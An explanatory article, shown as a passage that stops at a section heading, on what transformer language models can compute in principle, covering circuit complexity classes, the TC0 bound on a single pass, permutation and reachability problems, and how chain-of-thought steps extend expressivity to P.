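# What language models can compute in principle, and what that tells us about their capabilities

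## What does it mean to say what a model can do in principle?

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a continuation. Almost all current ones use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that use a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them using a huge body of text, until the program predicts the next word well.

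Most of what people know about the abilities of language models comes from running them. A smaller line of research sets training aside and studies which problems a transformer could solve if its weights could take any values. This set of problems is called the transformer's expressivity, and a problem belongs to it whether or not training would find the right weights. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* describes this approach as treating the transformer as an unusual kind of programmable computer. The tools come from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time, memory or circuitry they need.

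Some of the interest in expressivity comes from AI safety. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) defines assurance as any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned. In a single sentence, the paper suggests that a better understanding of what transformers can compute with intermediate steps may help with assurance by showing which capabilities language models can possess. This is relevant to a question the paper lists elsewhere, which is how anyone could prove that a model lacks a capability without testing it on every possible input.

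Failed tests alone cannot show that a model is unable to do a task in principle, because the model might succeed with a better prompt, no matter how many attempts have already failed.

### From text to the next token

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the transformer in a form that suits theorems. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, by adding a vector for the token itself to a vector for its position. An input of *n* tokens becomes a sequence of *n* vectors, and every later layer takes in and outputs *n* vectors.

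Each layer does two things. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. From every position's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the vector by a matrix of weights. To update position *i*, it takes the dot product of *i*'s query with the key of each position *j*, scales the result, and turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one:

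$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The result is an average of the values, weighted toward the positions with the best-matching keys. Another matrix then maps this average back to *d* numbers, and several such attention heads run side by side. In models that generate text, position *i* draws only on itself and earlier positions. The layer then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token.

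A model's design fixes the number of layers in a single pass. A longer input gives each layer more positions to handle, which the hardware can do in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. A prompt of 100,000 tokens goes through the same number of consecutive layers as a prompt of ten.

To produce more than one token, the program appends each new token to the input and runs the network again. This is the only way a result from the top of the network can re-enter at the bottom. Before it answers, a model may write tokens that it then reads back. Researchers call these tokens a chain of thought, and each one is an intermediate step. These steps matter a great deal to the theorems.

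### Three senses of "can"

The sentence "this model can multiply two 20-digit numbers" could mean three things. The weakest is that some setting of the weights would make a network of this design multiply correctly. A stronger meaning is that this trained model, with its current weights, would multiply correctly if somebody found the right way to ask. The strongest is that the model does multiply correctly when people ask in the ordinary way. Each meaning implies the weaker ones but not the stronger ones.

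Evaluators distinguish what a model does from what people can get it to do. Anwar and colleagues note that safety training often suppresses abilities. A benchmark would then record a hidden ability as missing. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can elicit, from absent ones, which need training.

It is not always clear whether a prompt reveals an ability or adds one. Anwar and colleagues give the case of a model that can add, and that learns to multiply from a prompt describing the multiplication algorithm in terms of additions. They leave open which of the two the prompt has done. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights themselves with a little further training, makes the distinction even less clear.

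In the plainest sense, a model can do a task if it does the task, but one observation isn't enough to establish even that. A single failure may come from ambiguous wording, an unstable run or a script that misread the answer, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items.

An assurance claim is a statement that a system has or lacks some property, backed by evidence that someone else can check. The sense of "can" that matters for such a claim depends on whether the claim is that an ability is present or missing. A hospital that wants to know that a system computes doses correctly needs the model to do so reliably in the conditions of use. It isn't enough that the model would do so with a cleverer prompt. If a developer claims that a system cannot carry out some dangerous task, evidence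 that it normally doesn't is too weak, since a determined user will choose the prompt. The developer must claim that nobody can get the model to do it.

A proof that no weights could solve the task would show that the model can't do it, even after fine-tuning. This makes the proposal by Anwar and colleagues attractive, though whether such a proof applies to any dangerous ability is a separate question.

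### Problems, growing inputs and the worst case

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions of one form, with inputs of every length *n*. "Does 10110 contain an odd number of ones?" is a single instance of the problem called parity, which is to answer that question for every string of zeros and ones. Theorists mostly stick to yes-or-no questions. This loses little generality, since a question with a long answer can be split into yes-or-no questions about the answer's digits.

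A claim about what a model can do in principle has to cover inputs of every length, because if inputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and a big enough table of answers solves any problem. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, that with a fixed maximum, many of the classes the theory is meant to distinguish become identical. The obvious objection is that real models do have a maximum, their context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example.

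Strobl and colleagues reply that the maximum length keeps growing, and that some of the theory seems to apply at modest lengths. They cite an experiment in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. But their own table of results includes a transformer, constructed by hand by Chiang and Cholak, that recognises parity. This weakens the example, because the failure may be due to training.

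"Solve" also has a strict meaning here. Under this worst-case standard, a model solves a problem only if it gives the right answer on every input of every length. Daniel Hsu, a machine-learning researcher at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that a transformer might handle special cases of a problem perfectly well even when it provably cannot solve the problem. A program that always answers "even" does not solve parity, yet it is right on exactly half the strings of any given length. So a proof that a model cannot solve a problem does not by itself predict a low benchmark score.

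### Circuits and five classes of problem

Theorists compare transformers to circuits, which are also layered. A circuit takes *n* bits as input and passes them through gates. A NOT gate flips a bit, an AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. Wires only run forwards. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Size corresponds to the total amount of work, and depth to the time the work takes when as much as possible is done in parallel.

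Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length *n*. In all the classes below, circuit size may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Theorists usually also require uniformity, which means that one simple procedure must generate the whole family. Without this condition, a family could have the answers wired in separately for each length, and could even "solve" problems that no computer can.

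**AC0** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs. One such problem is checking that every *a* comes before every *b* in a string of *a*'s and *b*'s. The circuit checks all pairs of positions simultaneously for a *b* followed by an *a* and combines the results with one large gate, so its depth does not depend on the length of the string.

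**TC0** adds gates that compare the number of 1s in their input with a threshold, such as a majority gate, which outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1. Parity is in TC0. For each number *k* up to *n*, one gate tests whether the input has at least *k* ones. A second level combines these results to test whether it has exactly *k* ones, for each odd *k*, and a final OR gate outputs 1 if any of those tests succeeds. The number of gates grows in proportion to *n*, but the depth stays constant. Sorting, multiplication and division are also in TC0, so they too can be done in constant depth.

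**NC1** restricts AND and OR gates to two inputs but lets depth grow with the logarithm of *n*. An example problem is to decide whether five cups in a row end up where they began after *n* instructions, each of which rearranges them. A circuit can merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 instructions take ten rounds. Following the cups one instruction at a time is easy, but finding the answer in a fixed number of rounds is hard. Strobl and colleagues point out that phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann" have a similar structure.

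**L** contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of *n*. That is enough memory to store a few pointers into the input, but not a copy of it. An example is connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a network of two-way links has a route between two given points.

**P** contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time polynomial in *n*. One example is deciding whether a given context-free grammar (a list of rules for expanding symbols into strings) can generate a given string.

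Each class contains the one before:

$$\mathrm{AC0} \subsetneq \mathrm{TC0} \subseteq \mathrm{NC1} \subseteq \mathrm{L} \subseteq \mathrm{P}$$

Only the first inclusion is known to be strict, because AC0 circuits provably cannot compute majority, which is a basic gate in TC0. Nobody has proved that any other inclusion in the chain is strict. As Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026, it remains open whether TC0 equals P. If it does, the last four classes are all the same. Most researchers conjecture that they differ.

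These limits depend on unproven conjectures. The cup problem is complete for NC1, which means that simple circuits can translate every problem in NC1 into it. If TC0 circuits could solve the cup problem, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. So the cup problem lies outside TC0 if and only if TC0 and NC1 differ. Similarly, connectivity lies outside TC0 if NC1 and L differ, and the grammar problem does if L and P differ. Anwar and colleagues write without qualification that a transformer cannot check connectivity in a single pass, but that claim also depends on a conjecture. Some problems are known to lie outside TC0 without any conjecture, such as computing the permanent of a matrix (a relative of the determinant), but this is a much harder problem, with no known polynomial-time method.

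### Impossibility and possibility results

Write $T_\theta$ for a transformer of a given design with weights $\theta$, and $f(x)$ for the right answer on input $x$. A possibility result has the form

$$\text{there is a } \theta \text{ such that for every } x,\ T_\theta(x) = f(x)$$

and an impossibility result is its exact negation:

$$\text{for every } \theta \text{ there is an } x \text{ such that } T_\theta(x) \neq f(x).$$

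The papers call results of the first kind lower bounds and results of the second kind upper bounds, because they bound the model's power from below and from above.

Theorists usually prove impossibility by simulation. They show that circuits of some class can compute whatever the transformer computes, for any weights, so the transformer can't solve any problem outside that class. For a single pass, under common assumptions about attention and numerical precision, the class is TC0. Such a result is interesting for assurance because it holds for every setting of the weights $\theta$, including whichever one training produces. More data, reinforcement learning or fine-tuning therefore can't overcome the limit. Letting the model write intermediate steps or call a calculator can help, because the theorem doesn't cover models that do so.

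To prove a possibility result, researchers typically choose the weights by hand, much as one would write a program. This proves that a suitable $\theta$ exists, but it gives no reason to think that training will find it. Strobl and colleagues call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability, and Anwar and colleagues warn that expressibility does not imply learnability. In a safety case, a possibility result mainly serves to block one way of arguing that an ability must be absent.

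This matters for the original proposal, which was about transformers with intermediate steps. Under suitable assumptions, these transformers can solve every problem in P if they can take polynomially many steps. The remaining impossibility results either concern problems outside P or apply to models limited in how many steps they can take.

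## What can a transformer compute in a single pass?

In a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic arithmetic can solve only problems in TC0, the class that constant-depth circuits with counting gates can solve. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves this for softmax attention, the kind that real models use, and the proof shows which design features cause the limit. Other assumptions about attention and arithmetic give other classes, some much smaller and one vastly larger.

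### Turning a transformer into a circuit

The proof assumes log precision, meaning that the number of bits per internal value grows with the logarithm of the input length *n*. Each position's vector has a fixed number of coordinates, so the whole vector takes at most *c* log *n* bits for some constant *c*. That is enough to store the position's number and pointers to a few other positions, but not a copy of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal consider this a fair picture of practice, where a value has 16 or 32 bits and the input may have thousands of tokens.

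A circuit of depth 3 can compute any function of *c* log *n* bits. Such a function has only $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ possible inputs. After a level of NOT gates, the circuit has one AND gate for each possible input, which outputs 1 only on that input. Each output bit then comes from an OR gate, which combines the AND gates for the inputs where that bit should be 1. The circuit is a lookup table, and its size is polynomial in *n* because its input is so short. A table for a function of all *n* tokens would need exponentially many gates.

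Attention has to add up *n* terms, one per position, and together these have too many bits for a table, so this step needs gates that count. Suppose the terms are whole numbers from 0 to $n^c$. A small table can turn each number *v* into a row of $n^c$ wires, exactly *v* of which carry a 1. The sum is then the total number of 1s on all the wires. Threshold gates can find this total the same way they count 1s for parity, and a final step writes it in binary. The depth is the same for every *n*. For numbers with a fractional part, *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) first brings the terms to a common denominator, which is easy because their denominators are all powers of two.

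Tables and addition circuits are enough to build a whole layer:

1. A table computes the attention score for each pair of positions, for all pairs in parallel.
2. An addition circuit sums the scores at each position.
3. A table divides each score by that sum and multiplies the result by the other position's vector.
4. An addition circuit adds these weighted vectors, which gives the attention average.
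5. A table computes the feed-forward network, which reads only its own position's vector and the outputs of a fixed number of heads.

If an addition circuit has depth *a*, a layer has depth 3 + *a* + 3 + *a* + 3. The input layer needs one more table, so a transformer with *D* layers becomes a circuit of depth

$$3 + (9 + 2a)D.$$

The input length does not appear in this formula. A longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper, so everything the transformer computes lies in TC0.

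The argument barely depends on the details of a layer. The score can be almost any function of two vectors, and the feed-forward network almost any function of its short input, so changing the activation function would not remove the limit. A score function can also give zero weight to later positions, so the proof covers the causal attention used in text generators as well as two-way attention, in which every position draws on the whole input. The circuit is too large to be practical, however. With 1,024 tokens and 40 bits per vector, the table for a single attention score would have $2^{80}$ AND gates, or about $10^{24}$.

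Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that the circuits are uniform, meaning that a program with logarithmic memory can print the circuit for any *n*. The proof assumes that the functions inside the transformer need no more memory than that, which is true of ordinary arithmetic. Merrill and colleagues had left the question of uniformity open in 2021. Without uniformity, a comparison with classes such as L and P would mean little.

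Transformers are practical to train because hardware can process all positions of a text in parallel, but this parallelism also keeps the circuit shallow. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff.

### Composing permutations of five objects

To show that the limit matters, theorists need a natural problem that probably lies outside TC0. They usually choose the cup problem from the previous section, which asks whether a sequence of *n* instructions returns five objects to their starting places. Each instruction is one of the 120 permutations of five objects, such as "swap the first two".

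A model that writes down the arrangement after each instruction only has to track which of 120 arrangements the objects are in. In a single pass, however, a model has to combine all *n* instructions in a fixed number of layers.

Counting doesn't obviously help, because the order of the instructions matters. Counting would be enough if there were only two objects. Each instruction would either swap them or leave them alone, so the final arrangement would depend only on whether the number of swaps was even. This is the parity problem, which TC0 circuits solve by counting.

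Strobl and colleagues credit David Barrington with proving in 1989 that the five-object problem is complete for NC1. His method turns any circuit of logarithmic depth into a sequence of permutations. For each gate, it builds a list of instructions, each of which applies one of two permutations depending on the value of one input bit. Together, the instructions produce a chosen five-cycle, a permutation that moves all five objects round in a single loop, if the gate outputs 1, and have no effect if it outputs 0.

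An input bit needs only one instruction, which applies the five-cycle σ if the bit is 1 and does nothing otherwise. The list for a NOT gate is the list for the gate's input, followed by an instruction that undoes σ. Its total effect is nothing if the input was 1 and $\sigma^{-1}$ if it was 0. Since $\sigma^{-1}$ is also a five-cycle, renaming the objects turns it into any other five-cycle.

The AND gate is the clever part. Suppose that one of its inputs has a list with effect σ and the other has a list with effect τ. Carry out both lists, then undo them in the same order:

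$$\sigma,\ \tau,\ \sigma^{-1},\ \tau^{-1}$$

If the first input is 0, both σ steps disappear and the τ steps cancel out, and vice versa if the second input is 0. If both are 1, the four steps don't cancel, because applying σ and then τ gives a different result from applying τ and then σ. For example, if σ moves the objects round 1→2→3→4→5→1 and τ moves them round 1→3→5→4→2→1, the four steps together move them round 1→3→2→5→4→1, which is another five-cycle. An AND gate and some NOT gates can replace an OR gate.

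Each level of AND gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth *k* log *n* gives at most $4^{k \log n} = n^{2k}$ instructions, which is polynomial. Writing out the list is trivial because each instruction depends on a single input bit. The permutation problem is therefore complete for NC1. This works only with five or more objects. With four or fewer, repeating the trick soon produces lists that have no effect on any input, and TC0 circuits can solve those versions of the problem.

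Therefore, if TC0 and NC1 differ, no log-precision transformer of fixed depth can solve the permutation problem in a single pass, whatever its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal propose using transformers to look for evidence against such conjectures. If a trained transformer generalised perfectly to harder instances of a problem than those it was trained on, this would hint that the problem is in TC0.

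### Reachability in a graph

The connectivity problem from the previous section, also called reachability, asks whether a route connects two given points, or nodes, in a network. When links run both ways, the problem is complete for L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory.

It is so general because any program with that little memory can be turned into a graph. The program has only polynomially many possible states, counting its place in the input as part of the state. Each state becomes a node, linked to the state that comes next. The program answers "yes" exactly when a route connects its starting state to the state in which it stops with "yes". The links need no direction because each state has only one successor.

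If TC0 circuits could decide reachability, they could solve everything in L, including the permutation problem. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, as conjectured, TC0 circuits can solve neither problem. Reachability is no easier with one-way links, since a two-way link is a pair of one-way links.

For some problems, the limit rests on a safer assumption. One is Horn-clause satisfiability, which asks whether a set of simple if-then rules can all hold at once. It is complete for P, so a transformer cannot solve it in a single pass unless TC0 equals P, which would be far more surprising than TC0 equalling NC1.

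### How the answer depends on the assumptions

Softmax attention gives every position some share of the weight. Theorists often study simpler rules, such as hard attention, which copies the value from the single position with the highest score. Averaging attention, also called saturated attention, takes the mean over all positions that tie for the highest score. The table below, which draws mostly on the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, gives the class of problems for each main combination of assumptions. Width means the length of each position's vector.

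| Attention | Bits per value | Further assumptions | Solvable in a single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Any number | None | Only part of AC0 |
| Averaging or softmax | Constant | Rounding during sums | At most AC0 |
| Averaging or softmax | Logarithmic in *n* | Fixed width | At most TC0 |
| Softmax | Constant | Width grows polynomially with *n* | All of AC0 |
| Softmax | Logarithmic in *n* | Width grows polynomially with *n* | All of TC0 |
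| Averaging | Unlimited | Any function inside a layer | Every problem |

**Hard or soft attention.** The early results concerned hard attention. In 2020, Michael Hahn proved that hard-attention transformers cannot solve parity, as Strobl and colleagues recount. His proof fixes some of the input bits so that every head's highest score lands on a fixed bit, whatever the other bits are. Repeating this for each layer leaves an output that depends on only a few of the remaining free bits. Flipping any other free bit changes the string's parity but not the output, so the transformer gets one of the two strings wrong. Yiding Hao and colleagues later showed that everything a hard-attention transformer computes lies in AC0.

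We can infer little about softmax models from these limits. Merrill and colleagues show that a single averaging head can solve the majority problem, which is outside AC0 and consists of deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros. The head gives every position the same score, so its average is the fraction of ones, and the next step compares this fraction with one half. They also trained one-layer transformers on the problem, using strings that averaged about 50 symbols, and tested them on strings averaging up to 250. The version without position vectors generalised best.

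Hahn also showed that a softmax transformer cannot remain both correct and confident about parity as strings get longer, if every part of the network is smooth, so that small changes stay small. This is because changing one bit in a string of *n* bits changes an average by only about 1/*n*. Chiang and Cholak's two hand-made parity solutions are consistent with this result. One is smooth, but the margin between its "yes" and "no" shrinks as strings get longer. The other stays confident by using a rescaling step called layer normalisation without the small constant that keeps its denominator away from zero. Strobl and colleagues know of no real implementation that leaves this constant out.

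**Precision.** Merrill and colleagues show that with unlimited precision, a one-layer transformer can solve any yes-or-no problem about strings of bits, including ones that no computer can solve. For each 1 in the input, it adds the fraction 1/*p*, where *p* is the *i*th prime number if the 1 is at position *i*. The string 101 gives 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10, and since 10 is the product of the first and third primes, the ones must be at positions 1 and 3. The sum therefore encodes the whole input, and the feed-forward step, which may be any function, converts it to the answer. This method fails if denominators are restricted to powers of two, as they are in computers.

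Constant precision makes the model too weak. To average over a long input, a head must give each position a weight of 1/*n*, and with a fixed number of bits this rounds to zero once *n* is large enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta therefore place constant-precision transformers in AC0. This result depends on when the rounding happens. If the hardware added *n* bits exactly and rounded only the final average to 0 or 1, the rounding would compute majority, which AC0 circuits cannot do. Strobl and colleagues list the effect of such rounding choices as future work.

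**Width.** If the vectors can get longer as the input does, log-precision transformers can solve every problem in TC0, so no smaller class can bound what they compute. But such transformers need more weights for longer inputs, while a single trained model has a fixed number. The exact class of problems that fixed-width transformers can solve is unknown.

A long enough prompt can partly make up for fixed weights. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that takes a description of a threshold circuit and an input to it, and outputs the circuit's answer. One set of weights works for all circuits up to a given depth, so with the right circuit description in its prompt, the transformer can compute any function in TC0 that a circuit of that depth can.

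The TC0 bound applies to both causal and two-way attention, but the choice between them affects which languages a hard-attention transformer can recognise. If each position in such a transformer can attend only to strictly earlier positions, and the vectors contain no position information, it recognises exactly the star-free languages. These include simple patterns such as "every *a* comes before every *b*", but not parity. With softmax attention, the choice affects how many layers a task needs.

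### Limits that need no conjecture

The TC0 bound is a theorem, but concluding that a particular problem is out of reach usually requires a conjecture. The permanent of a matrix is an exception. The known proof excludes it only from a version of TC0 with a stricter uniformity condition, so it applied to transformers only after Merrill and Sabharwal tightened their original bound to that version in a later paper. The AC0 cases in the table also need no conjecture, since AC0 provably excludes parity and majority.

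For softmax models with more than constant precision, unconditional limits on everyday tasks were long known only for one layer. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) was the first paper to go further, according to *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026). Chen, Peng and Wu study sequential function composition, which amounts to a chain of lookups. The prompt contains *D* tables followed by a query. Starting from a given value, the model looks up an entry in the first table, then uses that entry and part of the query to find an entry in the second table, and so on. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, so the one needed last comes first.

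Let *H* be the number of attention heads in a layer, *d* the length of the vectors they handle and *p* the number of bits per value. Chen and colleagues prove that a causal transformer with *D* layers cannot solve the task with *D* tables if

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4D}}.$$

A very small transformer can solve it with one more layer. The final token does one lookup per layer, and *Hdp* only has to grow as a power of log *n*.

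The proof treats each table's stretch of the prompt as a player in a communication game, with one round per layer. In each round, a token receives only a weighted sum of values and a sum of weights per head from an earlier stretch, which is at most 2*Hdp* bits however long the stretch is. No information travels back to earlier tokens, so the computation at a table's positions can't depend on which entry the final token will need. It can't prepare all the answers in advance either, because the query comes last and allows too many possibilities.

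Chen and colleagues then show that after *D* rounds, two different versions of the table needed last must have produced the same messages, even though they differ in the entry that the query requires. The final token therefore gives the same answer for both versions, and that answer is wrong for one of them. The proof holds even if the feed-forward networks can compute any function, so the limit comes entirely from how little information attention can carry between tokens.

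The theorem is extremely weak at realistic sizes. With two layers, it requires *Hdp* to be at most $n^{1/256}$, so even a width of 10 satisfies it only when the input has at least $10^{256}$ tokens. The limit is also of a different kind from the one conjectured for the permutation problem. Looking up a table entry is an AC0 operation, and a fixed number of lookups still has constant depth. Composing *D* functions is therefore well inside TC0, and a slightly deeper transformer can do it. But if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed number of layers is enough for the permutation problem.

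With two-way attention, a transformer can do the chain of lookups in fewer layers. The first layer can send the query to every position, and later layers can then repeatedly double the number of lookups chained together. About $2 \log D + 1$ layers are enough for $D$ tables. For 16 tables this is 9 layers, while a small causal transformer needs 17 once the input is long enough.

A similar lower bound for two-way transformers may be very hard to prove. Chen and colleagues show that such transformers, if their weights may differ between positions, can efficiently imitate circuits in which each gate's output depends only on how many of its inputs are 1. Proving that some task requires a width of at least $n^{\varepsilon}$, for some ε above zero, in every 18-layer transformer of this kind would therefore also give a new lower bound for such circuits of depth 3. Complexity theorists have no non-trivial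 lower bound for these depth-3 circuits, even when the number of wires is only proportional to *n*.

Arunachalam and colleagues have since extended the causal result to a more general lookup problem. A shallow quantum circuit followed by a single AND gate can solve this problem. Their proof reduces the new problem to the old one and gives a somewhat weaker bound. They observe that almost all known lower bounds on transformer width come from communication arguments. No such argument has yet shown that a log-precision transformer of any fixed depth fails on the permutation problem.

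## How much do intermediate steps add?

The limits on a single pass come from the model's fixed number of layers. A model that writes intermediate tokens goes through all its layers again for each one. With *D* layers and *t* intermediate steps, it can run up to (*t* + 1)*D* layers in sequence.

Attention to earlier positions can only move information up through the layers. The fifth layer at a new position reads what the fourth layer produced at earlier positions, so information climbs one layer each time it moves between positions, and it reaches the top of a *D*-layer network after *D* moves. A result gets from the top back to the bottom only when the model writes it as a token. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. Each token carries little information, less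 than 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

An intermediate token can carry a result back to the first layer only if it depends on what the model has computed. Li and colleagues use this to explain an older experiment by Jason Wei and colleagues, in which a model wrote only dots, as many as a worked solution would have had tokens, and did no better than when it answered directly. The dots were the same whatever the model had computed, so they carried no result back.

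### Four permutations, one step at a time

The cup problem from the previous sections shows the difference. Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE and the prompt contains four instructions. The model writes the new arrangement after each instruction.

| Step | Instruction | Arrangement the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the cups in places 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 | Move the last cup to the front | EBACD |
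| 3 | Swap the cups in places 2 and 3 | EABCD |
| 4 | Move the first cup to the end | ABCDE |

The cups are back where they started, so the answer is "yes".

At each step the model needs only the arrangement it has just written and the next instruction. There are 120 possible arrangements and 120 possible instructions, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every case. The same table works for any number of instructions.

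In a single pass, the model can't wait for the result of instruction 2 before it starts on instruction 3, but it can merge neighbouring instructions. Instructions 1 and 2 together turn ABCDE into EBACD. Instructions 3 and 4 together turn ABCDE into CBDEA, so they take the cups from places 3, 2, 4, 5 and 1, in that order. Applying this rule to EBACD gives ABCDE, the same answer as before.

This took two rounds of merging, and 100,000 instructions would take 17. A few dozen layers might be enough for 17 rounds, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed number is enough for every length.

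Li and colleagues trained transformers on this task. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Models that wrote out the running result did well, even with few layers. Some of the improvement could have come from the extra information in the training data, so they also trained models to predict the running results at the input positions without reading them back. Those models did not do well, which suggests that the improvement came from reading the results back.

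### Simulating a computer with tokens

The cup problem is a regular language, meaning a problem that a finite automaton can solve. A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can recognise any regular language with *n* + 1 intermediate steps, where *n* is the number of symbols in the input. The transformer writes the automaton's state after each symbol and then the answer.

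They extend this to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of states and one or more tapes divided into cells, with a head that reads and writes on each tape. At every step, the machine looks up its current state and the symbols under its heads in a fixed table, which gives the new state, the symbols to write and the direction to move each head.

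The difficulty is the tape, which can become far too long to fit in one token. The transformer therefore never writes out the whole tape. Each token records only what changed in one step, namely the new state, the symbols written and the moves. As Kolaitis and Sengupta outline it, the model then recovers the symbol under a head from this history:

1. It adds up the head's moves so far, which gives the current cell.
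2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was on that cell.
3. It reads off the symbol that the head wrote at that step.

Suppose a head writes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in turn, moving right, right, left and left. The moves cancel out, so the head is back on its starting cell, where it last wrote *a*. If it now writes *e* and moves right, it reaches the cell where it wrote *b* and then *d*. It reads *d*, because *d* replaced *b*.

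Attention has trouble with the first two operations because it computes averages. If the moves add up to *h*, the model gets *h*/*i* at position *i*, so two visits to the same cell produce different fractions. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a vector and rescales the result to a fixed length. They apply it to the vector (*h*/*i*, 1/*i*, −*h*/*i*, −1/*i*). Rescaling removes the common factor 1/*i*, and the dot product of the normalised vectors for cells *q* and *k* is

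$$\frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}},$$

which equals 1 if *q* = *k* and is smaller otherwise. An extra term in the attention score breaks ties in favour of the most recent visit.

The margin is tiny. The dot product is 0.997 for cells 3 and 4, and only about five billionths less than 1 for cells 100 and 101. The construction therefore uses saturated attention, which gives weight only to the positions with the top score. Softmax attention would spread its weight over many neighbouring cells unless the model magnified the scores enormously.

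Merrill and Sabharwal also assume log precision, now relative to the combined length of the input and the written tokens, and strict causal masking, under which a position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself. Their least standard assumption is projected pre-norm, which the construction needs. Many transformers use standard pre-norm, which normalises the whole vector before each part of a layer. With projected pre-norm, the model first applies a matrix to the vector and can thus normalise only the numbers it selects.

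For the opposite direction, a Turing machine has to imitate the transformer, which it can do by storing every key and value on its tapes. The transformer makes about *n* + *t* passes, and in each one the new token attends to at most *n* + *t* positions, so the machine has about (*n* + *t*)² pairs to process. Each pair takes little time because the numbers are short.

Write TIME(*t*) for the problems that a Turing machine can solve in time proportional to *t*, and CoT(*t*) for those that a transformer can solve with a number of intermediate steps proportional to *t*. Up to logarithmic factors in the last term, the two simulations give

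$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{TIME}(t^2+n^2).$$

The second inclusion holds with or without the special normalisation, masking and saturated attention, so the upper limit is better supported for ordinary models than the claim that they can reach it.

### What each budget of steps allows

These simulations lead to a classification by the number of steps. The table includes the single pass for comparison.

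| Intermediate steps | Enough for | At most |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some problems in TC0 | TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | No known gain | L |
| Proportional to *n* | All regular languages and all problems solvable in linear time | Context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial in *n* | All of P | P |

The bound of L for logarithmically many steps comes from counting memory. A program can store the tokens written so far and recompute each pass. Each pass needs only logarithmic working memory, because TC0 lies within L. For *t* steps on an input of length *n*, the total memory is proportional to *t* + log *n*, which is logarithmic in *n* if *t* is.

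Li and colleagues give an argument that lowers this bound to TC0. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, a chain of *c* log *n* tokens can take only

$$V^{c\log n} = n^{c\log V}$$

different forms, which is polynomial. A circuit can try them all in parallel, check which one the model would actually write, and output the answer that goes with it. If a single pass is in TC0, so is this. Merrill and Sabharwal had left open whether logarithmically many steps might solve problems complete for L, such as reachability with two-way links. By this argument they can't, unless TC0 and L are equal.

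The exact result by Li and colleagues covers fixed-point numbers, even if the hardware rounds after every addition. They leave open whether a single pass stays in TC0 when the hardware rounds floating-point numbers this way.

**Linear steps.** A linear number of steps is enough for the permutation problem and for anything else a Turing machine can do in linear time. The class of problems solvable with linear steps lies somewhere between the regular languages and the much larger class of context-sensitive languages, which includes everything solvable with memory proportional to *n*. Its exact position is unknown. Linear steps can't handle all context-free languages unless these can be parsed in roughly quadratic time, and the best known parsing methods take about as long as multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices.

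**Polynomial steps.** If *t* is polynomial, so is *t*² + *n*², and the two simulations together show that the transformers in the construction solve exactly the problems in P. These include Horn-clause satisfiability and others that are probably far beyond what a single pass can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They point out that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. For an input of 10,000 tokens, *n*² steps would mean generating 100 million tokens.

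### Circuits, arithmetic and dynamic programming

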